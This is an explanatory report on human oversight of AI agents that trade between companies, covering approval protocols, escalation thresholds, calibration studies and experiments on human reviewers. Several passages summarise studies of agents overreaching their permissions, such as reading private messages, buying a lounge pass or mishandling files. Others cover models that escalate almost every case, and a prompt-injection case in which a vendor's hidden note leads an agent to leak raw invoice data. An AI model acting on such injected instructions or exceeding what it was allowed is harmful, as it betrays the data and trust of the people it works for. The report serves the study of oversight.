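According to a working draft quoted by AGNTCY, the A2A protocol does not define what an approval covers, how long it remains valid or how anyone can revoke it. Under the draft, agents must not assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for this. A2A messages also have no standard field for the operation the caller wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from free text. For example, a manager may approve "the server order" at $16,000 while the supplier's agent treats the approval as also covering an installation service. AGNTCY uses this gap to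 promote its own identity tools, but the draft's wording supports its description.

AG2's *Advanced* page, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, describes how the calling company's side handles a remote agent's request for input. The AG2 client passes the question to a function on that side and sends back the reply. In the example, the function waits for somebody to type an answer. A developer could have another language model answer instead, and the remote company would receive a reply in the same form. The protocol therefore carries the request for human input but doesn't prove that a human answered.

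The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, connects agents to tools and data, including those of other companies. The system that provides a tool, called the server, can request information from the user of the client, the application that called it. The protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) page describes two ways to do this. The client can show the user a form, or it can send them to a web address for sensitive information that must not pass through the client, such as a password. A draft of the protocol requires the client to show which server is requesting the information and to let the user decline or cancel. With a form, the user must also be able to change the answers before sending them.

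Before the July 2026 revision, the server could send its question while the original call stayed active, as Körbächer explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026). Now the server ends the call and returns a list of the inputs it still needs, with a token for resuming the work, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* documentation. The protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* specification no longer supports the old method. The new design should suit human review better, because a manager can take an hour to answer without the server keeping a call open. But the client may never return with the answer, and if it does, the price or stock may have changed.

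The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced with more than 60 other organisations in September 2025, handles purchases using mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user authorised. In the original version, a user who is present reviews the final basket and signs a mandate for it just before the commitment. A user who will be absent signs a mandate in advance that describes the goods and sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date, so the review takes place when the user grants authority. The merchant can still require the user to return and confirm the purchase. The payment network receives a signal showing whether an agent took part and whether the user was present.

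A signed mandate is better evidence of approval than a text reply, but it was designed around a shopper who spends their own money. A company has to decide which employees can sign, up to what amount, and whether a large order needs two signatures. It also needs a way to withdraw a mandate. If the manager in the server purchase had signed a mandate for $20,000, correcting the limit in the company's database would not have changed the signed document that the supplier relied on.

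None of the three protocols specifies which employee should answer or who takes over when that person is on leave. Two companies that connect their agents should agree on which role at each firm will answer, the deadline, and what happens if it passes. For a purchase, the safest default is usually not to go ahead without an answer. An unanswered question about a hospital's oxygen delivery, however, should go to another person, because cancelling the order would be unsafe.

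### Which company is responsible for oversight

It is not settled which firm should make sure that somebody reviews the decision. The responsibility could fall to whoever runs the orchestration layer, to each firm for its own agent, or to the firm that deals with the affected person.

The orchestration layer is the software that assigns tasks to the agents and collects their results. Its operator can often see more of the chain than anyone else and can pause the next task. Making the operator responsible for review also prevents each firm from assuming that another has done it. This works well for applications like those Luo and Leon-Garcia describe, in which one specification covers every agent and one orchestrator controls the whole application.

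A negotiation between a buyer and a supplier may have no such operator, because each company orchestrates only its own side. If the buyer ran the orchestration layer, the supplier would have good reason not to let that layer supervise its sales agent. A marketplace could run the layer more neutrally, but one that earns a fee on every completed sale has an incentive to let doubtful sales proceed.

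Giving each firm responsibility for its own agent places responsibility with the firm that can control it. Only the buyer, for example, can lower the purchasing agent's limit or shut the agent down. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. Similarly, once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

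The weakness is that every firm can supervise its own agent properly and still miss a failure that arises between firms. In the previous section's example, forty buyers rejected the same supplier, and each had a reasonable answer from the compliance service. Reid and colleagues propose filling this gap with shared monitoring across all the participants, which someone would have to run and pay for.

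Affected people can most easily find the firm they dealt with directly. A rejected applicant knows the bank's name but may never have heard of the company that calculated the score. However, the bank may be unable to explain or correct the score, and under the *SCHUFA* ruling the scoring company may itself count as having made the decision. A small retailer at the end of a chain could also have to answer for the systems of much larger suppliers.

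These duties can be divided. It seems best to make each firm responsible for its own agent by default, since a reviewer who can't stop anything is of little use. The contract should then name one firm to coordinate requests that involve several companies. The firm facing the affected person should receive appeals, and the firms behind it should have to answer its questions within a fixed time. This is a judgement based on incentives, as there is no good comparison of how these allocations perform between companies that use AI agents.

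### What securities trading shows

Companies have used automated decisions to trade shares with each other for decades, and some of the failures have been very expensive. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its system sent faulty orders for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described the causes in a 2013 order.

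Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The new orders activated an old, unused program on that server. The program could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

People had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. One of its accounts had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that would block orders. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program there too. The New York Stock Exchange later cancelled trades in only six stocks.

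The SEC had already adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010. The rule requires brokers with access to a market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous because of their price or size. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over these checks, even when a customer's algorithm creates the order. Knight, the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, paid $12 million.

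The EU's *Delegated Regulation 2017/589* sets more detailed requirements for algorithmic trading. Before an order goes out, the firm's system must check the order's price, value and volume, and limit the number of messages the system sends. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. If the controls block an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk management function must check it and a designated person must authorise it.

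Both sets of rules give people work they can keep up with. People set the limits in advance, watch for trouble and decide exceptional cases, while software checks each order. A company with purchasing agents could do the same by having software block orders that exceed its spending limits and letting named employees halt the agents. The US rule also suggests another answer to the dispute over responsibility. A marketplace or payment provider that handles every commitment could apply its own limits, whoever owns the agent.

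The comparison with share trading fails in several respects. A share order has a price, a quantity and a standard meaning, so software can easily detect one that is too large. But an agent may agree to an exclusivity clause or a vague promise of "priority support", which no numerical limit would catch. Share traders also reach the market through regulated brokers and exchanges, while a buyer's agent may deal directly with any supplier that has a compatible system.

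Stopping is simpler in trading too. A kill switch cancels unfilled orders, and a firm can usually sell unwanted shares, though perhaps at a heavy loss, whereas a manufacturer may find no buyer for unwanted custom parts. Shutting down the manufacturer's purchasing agent would leave existing contracts in force, and any other agents it had started might keep working unless they were shut down too. The shutdown could also cause harm if the factory were waiting for materials.

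Finally, trading controls mainly protect the firm and the market from bad orders. They were not designed to help an outsider contest a refusal, so even a purchasing system that copied them exactly could keep rejecting an honest supplier.

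## When should an AI agent stop and ask a person?

An AI agent should ask a person when the harm expected from acting alone outweighs the time and effort of a review. That depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. Handing a decision to a person instead of carrying it out is called escalation. A company can make its agent escalate whenever its confidence falls too low, or whenever the decision has a visible feature, such as a large sum of money. Confidence adapts better to individual cases, but it is useful only if it matches how often the agent is right, and in many language models it does not.

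### The basic rule

Suppose that a review costs *c*, a wrong action costs *w*, and the agent is right with probability *p*. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*w*. If it asks, and the reviewer always finds the right answer, the cost is *c*. Asking is cheaper when *c* < (1 − *p*)*w*, which rearranges to

*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*.

An agent should ask a person when its estimated probability of being right is below the escalation threshold, which is one minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $20 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 80 per cent. An agent with a 75 per cent chance of being right should ask, because acting would cost $25 on average. At 90 per cent, acting would cost only $10 on average, so the agent should act. If an error costs less than a review, the agent should never ask.

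The rule assumes that the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it rates 100 orders at 90 per cent, about 90 of them should be right. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost for a perfectly calibrated system, and show that a consistent bias in either direction raises that cost. For example, an agent that overstates its chances of being right by ten points will report 80 per cent when the true figure is 70. It will then place an order with an expected loss of $30 to avoid a $20 review.

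### When the other company bears the loss

Suppose a wrong order for custom parts costs the buyer $100 in return charges and the supplier $900 in material it has already cut. The buyer's own threshold is still 80 per cent, but the threshold for the two firms together is 98 per cent, because an error costs them $1,000. Whenever the agent's chance of being right is between these figures, not asking saves the buyer money but loses money for the two firms combined.

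Reviewing 100 such orders would cost the buyer $2,000. If each order has a 90 per cent chance of being right, about ten would be wrong without reviews, and the buyer would lose $1,000 and the supplier $9,000. The buyer has no reason to review the orders, because the reviews would cost it more than the errors.

The firms could correct this by making the buyer pay for the supplier's losses, which would raise the buyer's threshold to 98 per cent. Alternatively, the supplier could pay for the reviews, since each $20 review would save it $90 on average. Both solutions require knowing the supplier's loss, which only the supplier knows and has a reason to exaggerate. A fixed sum agreed in advance would be less accurate but would avoid an argument after every error.

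The problem is worse when an agent wrongly rejects a supplier. The mistake costs the buyer almost nothing if it can buy elsewhere, so under the basic rule it would never pay for a review. The rejected supplier has no contract with the buyer and so cannot negotiate a higher threshold. Unless the law or the buyer's own policy requires it to count the supplier's loss, the buyer will leave that loss out.

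### When the reviewer can also be wrong

A reviewer may approve a bad order. If the reviewer catches an error with probability *d*, a review prevents only a fraction *d* of the expected loss. The agent should then ask when *c* < (1 − *p*)*dw*, so the threshold for *p* becomes 1 − *c*/(*dw*). The table shows the thresholds for a $20 review.

| Chance that the reviewer catches an error | Error costs $100 | Error costs $1,000 |
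|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 98% |
| 80% | 75% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 96% |
| 20% | Never ask | 90% |

The threshold falls as reviewers get worse, because their reviews catch fewer errors, but that does not make it safe for the agent to act alone. If reviewers catch only one error in five, the company may do better to improve the reviews or decline doubtful orders. The next section covers how many errors reviewers catch.

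The formula also assumes that reviewers never refuse a good order. If they wrongly refused 5 per cent of good orders, and each refusal cost $50, a typical review would cost over $2 more. The formula leaves out the chance that an offer expires during the review. It also treats every error as equally easy to catch, but an order that looks plausible to the agent may look plausible to the reviewer too.

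A different formula applies when the person makes the decision afresh instead of looking for errors. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can pass its task to a more reliable senior. If the senior is right with probability *q* and the junior has no work left to do, the threshold is *q* − *c*/*w*. This threshold never exceeds *q*, however large the possible loss. An agent that is right 97 per cent of the time should therefore not hand its decisions to a person who is right 95 per cent of the time. It might still benefit from a reviewer who catches 95 per cent of its errors, because the threshold for asking that reviewer would be just under 98 per cent if a review costs $20 and an error costs $1,000.

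The cost and quality of a review can also depend on how many requests the reviewer receives. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), the reviewer becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, so the best threshold depends on how often the agents ask. *Queue & AI* (2026) instead counts the delay to other work in the queue as part of a review's cost. For example, if a $20 review delays other orders at a cost of $15, the threshold for a $100 error falls from 80 to 65 per cent. A buyer that raises its threshold to protect its suppliers may therefore also need more reviewers.

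### Errors across several steps

A finished decision may fall short of the reliability threshold even if every agent in the chain meets it. If five independent steps are each 98 per cent reliable, the probability that all five are correct is 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 90 per cent. If an error costs $1,000, the expected loss is about $96, nearly five times the cost of a review. The firms should therefore compare the threshold with the reliability of the whole chain. To achieve 98 per cent overall, each of the five steps would have to be about 99.6 per cent reliable.

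This calculation is hard to do across companies because each firm knows only its own error rate. It also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when firms use the same models, as the first section explained.

Shared errors do not always make a chain less reliable. If all five steps fail on the same 2 per cent of orders, the chain is still right 98 per cent of the time. Shared errors do more harm when one agent is supposed to check another. If one agent is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and a second agent misses 2 per cent of those errors, an error gets past both agents in only one case in 2,500. But if both agents fail on the same cases, an error gets past them in one case in 50. A company that relied on the lower figure might wrongly conclude that it did not need a human reviewer.

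Several studies have found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the source of the 60 per cent figure in the first section, found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. But choosing a model from a different developer may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found no clear difference in shared errors between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs.

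Voting among several models does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Some shared errors in such tests may come from mistakes in the answer key, and none of these tests involved agents trading with each other. Still, the results suggest that agreement between two firms' agents is a poor reason to skip human review.

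### How language models decide when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, two each from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The models had to predict recorded human decisions: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labelled a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. The researchers also used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars as a separate check.

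In each trial, the model first made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. It then saw its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate. Most prompts included an accuracy signal, which reported how well a simple statistical rule predicted similar cases. For example, the prompt might state that lenders approved 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers used the results to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

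The implicit thresholds ranged from 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100 per cent means that, on the researchers' fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if the signal indicated perfect accuracy. Under the basic rule, a threshold of 53 per cent would suit errors that cost about twice as much as a review, while GPT-5-nano's threshold of 91 per cent would suit errors that cost 11 times as much. Neither size nor architecture predicted a model's threshold. A company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini could therefore lose much of its human review without intending to.

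The researchers estimated each model's confidence from how often it still escalated after they removed the signal. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition, or 66 per cent. GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence averaged 80 per cent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 per cent, but it was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of comments. These estimates are indirect, since a model might also escalate for reasons unrelated to confidence.

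The researchers then tried to improve the decisions. They told two models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, which implies that a model should escalate when it is less than 75 per cent sure of being right. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The figures below show how often the model made the better choice between acting and escalating, by that weighting.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
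|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Longer reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less often, so its choices did not improve overall. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini made the more expensive choice in about one case in eight.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained the Qwen model on examples showing how to read the accuracy from the signal, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. It then made almost perfect choices, including on the film data, which was left out of the training. When the researchers removed the signal in two of the datasets, the model's score fell to about 84 per cent. It still did the arithmetic correctly but used a made-up accuracy figure, typically between 75 and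 85 per cent. When errors cost four times as much as escalating, only 48 to 68 per cent of its choices were right.

The training therefore taught the model to apply the rule, but not to estimate its own reliability. A purchasing agent would need a similar signal, perhaps the share of its past orders of the same kind that were right. Such a record may not exist for an unusual contract.

These tests counted a prediction as right if it matched the recorded decision. If a lender had unfairly refused an applicant, a model that predicted the refusal would count as right. The experiments therefore show how well models decide when to defer to a person's choice, not how well they avoid harm. The tasks had only two possible answers and fixed costs. Newer models may behave differently, and because a model's size did not predict its threshold, a company would have to test any new model before relying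 on it.

### Predicting errors with a second model

A company can train a second model to predict the agent's errors, instead of relying on the agent to judge itself. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules. The second model is a simple statistical one that uses the probabilities the language model assigned to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it marked the evidence or the rules as inconclusive.

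On English texts, this worked better than using the answer probabilities alone. For GPT-4o mini, the chance that a correct answer received a higher score than a wrong one rose from about 84 to 93 per cent. Out of roughly 900 cases, the number sent to reviewers fell from 331 to 148. The calculated cost was $38, compared with $132 for the best of the simpler measures.

The dollar savings compared with never escalating are exaggerated because the published cost formula counts the same benefit twice. It adds a cost for every error the system misses and also subtracts the avoided loss for every error it catches. The improvement in ranking right and wrong answers does not depend on this formula.

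Results were weaker on short videos in 12 languages. The method reduced the calculated cost for GPT-4o mini from $37 to $22, but did not reduce it for the Qwen and Llama models. The method also needs examples with known answers, about 800 for the videos and 3,500 for the texts. A company could collect these for routine invoices, but probably not for rare contracts. A buyer also could not easily apply the method to a supplier's agent, because the buyer would not see the probabilities behind that agent's answers.

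Knowing why a case is uncertain may be useful even without a large set of examples. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with unclear evidence to senior reviewers and using cases the rules do not cover to improve the rules. Similarly, a purchasing manager could fill in a missing delivery date for one order, but might need to change the company's policy if it does not say whether agents may accept exclusivity clauses.

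Bachar and colleagues also found that asking the models to reason step by step inflated their confidence and made it less accurate. This fits the Qwen result above, in which reasoning helped only when the prompt also stated the costs. Longer reasoning may help a model apply a rule, but it does not make the model's confidence trustworthy.

### When a confident agent should still ask

Even an agent that is very likely to be right may need to ask a person if an error could be disastrous. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language-model agents with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist review medical cases in up to three tiers. Each agent rates the risk, gives its confidence in that rating and recommends whether to escalate. The system can also ask for a human doctor.

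The agents were typically more confident when the system asked for a doctor than when it did not. Confidence above about 90 per cent occurred mostly in cases that the system rated as high or critical risk. The agents were confident about the danger, not about having a safe solution, and an agent that is 95 per cent sure that a patient is in danger has a good reason to call a doctor.

Kim and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sophisticated ability to recognise cases that need human judgement. However, the prompt told the agents to escalate high-risk cases, so they may simply have followed instructions. That would still be useful, since it suggests designers can make an agent escalate for reasons other than low confidence.

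Six doctors assessed the system on 20 triage cases, deciding each case themselves before seeing the system's answer. Their feedback raised the system's score from 8 correct answers to 12 and did not turn any correct answer into a wrong one. The doctors agreed moderately about whether human review had been necessary, but hardly at all about how well the system had handled the safety risks. The study is too small to measure the benefit of review reliably.

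### Several agents sharing one person

A separate threshold for each order does not account for the other agents waiting for the same manager. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, ask a person, or continue with work that does not depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

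In this model, an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask a person sooner than an idle agent should. If it still has to calculate delivery costs, for example, it can ask the manager for the latest acceptable delivery date and keep working while it waits. An idle agent might do better to search earlier orders before asking. In one calculation, one extra unit of work increased the chance that the person had to answer the agent's question, from 50 to 75 per cent, although the agent followed the best strategy in both cases. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's time.

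The best order for answering questions can also change when another agent joins the queue. Suppose agent A has an urgent task and a 75 per cent chance of finding its answer in the records, while agent B has a less urgent task and only a 10 per cent chance. With just these two, the manager should answer A first. If agent C then joins with a question that only the manager can answer, the manager should answer B first while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for C. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on each task alone can always give the best order.

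The alternative method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, and uses these estimates to decide who should ask. Across 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07 per cent above the lowest possible. Its cost was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three simple rules, which included always asking and searching once before asking.

The researchers also ran a procurement test with real language-model agents and a scripted person. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could meet a deadline, but its instructions didn't give the deadline. When searching was expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, the method saved 11 per cent compared with a version that ignored the shared queue, though the saving varied widely across the ten trials. When searching was expensive but the person was always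 available, it saved nothing.

The model assumes that every answer is correct and that agents never act on a guess, so it cannot show how many errors a review would prevent. It also has one controller that manages every question. But between companies, a supplier's agent may have to wait for the buyer's manager, who has little reason to answer its questions before those from the buyer's own agents.

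### Confidence thresholds or fixed triggers

A fixed trigger makes the agent ask a person whenever a decision has a certain feature, however confident the agent is. The most useful features are how much money is involved, whether the decision is irreversible, and whether the situation is new. For example, a company could require approval for any order above $10,000, any purchase it cannot cancel, and any first order from a new supplier.

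Confidence thresholds are safer for frequent, similar decisions when mistakes cause only modest losses and the company soon learns whether each decision was right. A firm that processes thousands of invoices a month can compare its agent's confidence with the actual error rate and adjust the threshold. A trigger based on amount would send large but routine invoices to a manager and let through a small one with obvious signs of fraud.

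Fixed triggers are safer when errors are rare but severe. If a $20 review could prevent a $1 million loss, the basic rule gives a threshold of 99.998 per cent, so the agent could act alone only if it was wrong less than once in 50,000 decisions. A company that makes ten such purchases a year could never verify that error rate, so it is better to require approval every time.

Triggers based on novelty address the risk that an agent will be just as confident in an unfamiliar case as in a familiar one. The company can define unfamiliar cases in advance so that ordinary software, rather than the agent, detects them.

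Fixed triggers also work better than confidence thresholds when the agent has the wrong information. The agent in the server purchase had no reason to doubt its outdated limit, so a confidence threshold would probably not have stopped it, but a separate rule requiring approval above $10,000 would have. A hostile counterparty may also make an agent more confident by sending misleading messages. Those messages cannot change the amount of an order, but the counterparty could still propose several smaller orders if there is no limit on the total.

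If a company sets the amount for a fixed trigger too low, its managers will receive many harmless orders and may start approving them without much thought, but if it sets the amount too high, the trigger will miss most errors. Fixed triggers make sense for severe, irreversible or unfamiliar decisions, and a tested confidence threshold makes sense for the rest. The company should also review a random sample of the orders that neither method stopped, because both would miss a confident mistake in a small, routine order.

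Fixed triggers are also useful between companies because both sides can check them. A supplier can see that an order exceeded $10,000 and ask for proof that a person approved it. A contract that relied only on the agent's confidence would be difficult to enforce, because the supplier cannot see whether the buyer's agent was 97 or 99 per cent sure.

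## Do human reviewers catch the errors sent to them?

Human reviewers catch many of the errors that AI agents make, but also approve many. In three experiments from 2026, people supervising agents stopped or corrected between a third and three quarters of the errors they encountered, depending on the task and the information they had. Real reviewers may do worse, because errors in ordinary business are rarer than in experiments and so easier to overlook. The law usually requires reviewers to be competent and to have authority, but it does not specify how many errors they should catch.

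### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

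A provider could supply a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without testing whether users catch errors. A regulator might object that such oversight isn't "effective", but the article doesn't say how to measure effectiveness. Technical standards may add detail, but according to Nannini and colleagues, the standard covering human oversight was still a confidential working draft in early 2026. They argue that it will have to address agents that take many steps between human checks.

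Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. European data protection authorities had already taken a similar position in their guidelines on the GDPR. They do not accept token human involvement, and they expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

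California's rules on automated decisions count a reviewer as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules don't apply to a business whose reviewers meet this test, so a business has a reason to overstate how well its reviewers meet it.

A purchasing manager could satisfy all of these laws and still approve half the bad orders. Whether that happens is a question for experiments.

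### People supervising AI agents

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied programmers who checked a coding agent's work.

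| Experiment | Participants | How common the errors were | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers, 12 decisions each | Half of the requests | 45% with a plain prompt, 76% with organised evidence |
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, 6 tasks each | Hidden defects in a third of the tasks | 39% |

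One scenario from Hossain and colleagues resembles a chain between companies. A user tells an agent to send an external auditor only the summary totals from some supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the file instead. The agent's request to send the file looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name.

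A reviewer can recognise a forbidden request only by connecting the file with its origin and the user's original instruction. Participants who saw a short description of the next action approved 55 per cent of the forbidden requests. The approval rate fell to 43 per cent with exact details of the action, and to 33 per cent when the original instruction and a chronological log were added. It was 24 per cent with a fourth display, which stated in one sentence what the earlier steps and the pending action would do together.

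Reviewers took longer to decide when they had better information, with a median of 33 seconds for the fourth display and 16 seconds for the plain prompt. The advantage of the fourth display over the log, which contained the same facts, is uncertain because each group had only 20 people. It also disappeared when the violation depended on several intermediate files. When decisions are made across companies, some of those files might be on another firm's systems, and no display could show them without that firm's cooperation.

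In Yan's study, the overreaching actions included reading private messages and buying an airport lounge pass. For a second group, a language model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven overreaching ones. These participants blocked 54 per cent of the seven, so nearly halving the number of prompts did not make them more careful. A third group set rules in advance. They mostly chose to be asked each time, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

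Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Of the people who approved every action, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the request but which few travellers would mind. Yan worked alone and without an ethics review. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the third group, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable.

Errors were more clearly defined for the programmers, because each hidden defect violated a written requirement. The defects passed the automatic checks, but the participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks in which they found the defect as on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per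 cent, but each group had only six or seven people.

Seeing an obvious failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Programmers found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a manager who has just rejected a bad order will examine the next one closely and be less careful with the one after that.

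*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three real laboratory experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors made by one group of agents. The agents also corrected each other, so some of the errors the person missed were still caught.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and that research in real settings has only begun. At least a third of the cases in the three experiments contained an error, and this artificially high rate matters a great deal. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A manager who sees one bad order a month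 probably faces a similar problem, although reading orders is different from searching images.

### When experts see an AI's advice

Many reviewers are experts who receive a recommendation and then make the decision themselves. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. These losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

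This gives a company a reason to use reviewers who have information that its system lacks. For instance, a manager may know that the factory will close next week, before an order that looks correct in the agent's data would arrive. A manager who sees only the agent's data has less to add. The experiments in the meta-analysis predate most current agents, but later studies also show experts following bad advice.

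Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

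In a later trial, physicians trained to use AI still scored lower when its advice contained errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six fictional patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored an average of 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for those given correct advice, according to Patel, who writes a healthcare newsletter. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

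Reviewers may be better at resisting bad advice if they give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0 per cent among the general public and 3.9 per cent among cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The study did not test whether answering first caused these low rates. It also measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they noticed problems the AI did not mention.

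The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct a mistake when the correction took extra work. Many approval screens create the same problem by letting a manager approve an order with one click but requiring a written explanation to refuse it.

### Approval habits at work

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking them to approve each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this as a sign that oversight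 changes form with experience rather than disappearing.

In a separate post, Anthropic said that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. This figure comes from the company that sells the agent, and it does not show how many errors users missed. A 93 per cent approval rate would be reasonable if 93 per cent of the requests were safe, but worrying if only 80 per cent were. Telling these cases apart requires knowing independently which requests were unsafe.

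Reports of damage show some of the ways approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people rarely report uneventful sessions.

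An approval is also weak evidence of what a person wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. If a manager clicks through twenty orders late on a Friday, an AI purchasing agent should not treat those approvals as permission to place similar orders without asking.

### Health insurance in the United States

American health insurance is the most extensive real-world case of automated decisions that pass between organisations with a person nominally in charge. In a process called prior authorisation, a doctor's office asks an insurer to approve a treatment. The insurer or its contractor checks the request, often with software, and approves or denies it. Some hospitals now use AI to write the requests and appeals. The best-documented disputes involve older algorithms rather than AI agents, but the reviewers' position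 is similar.

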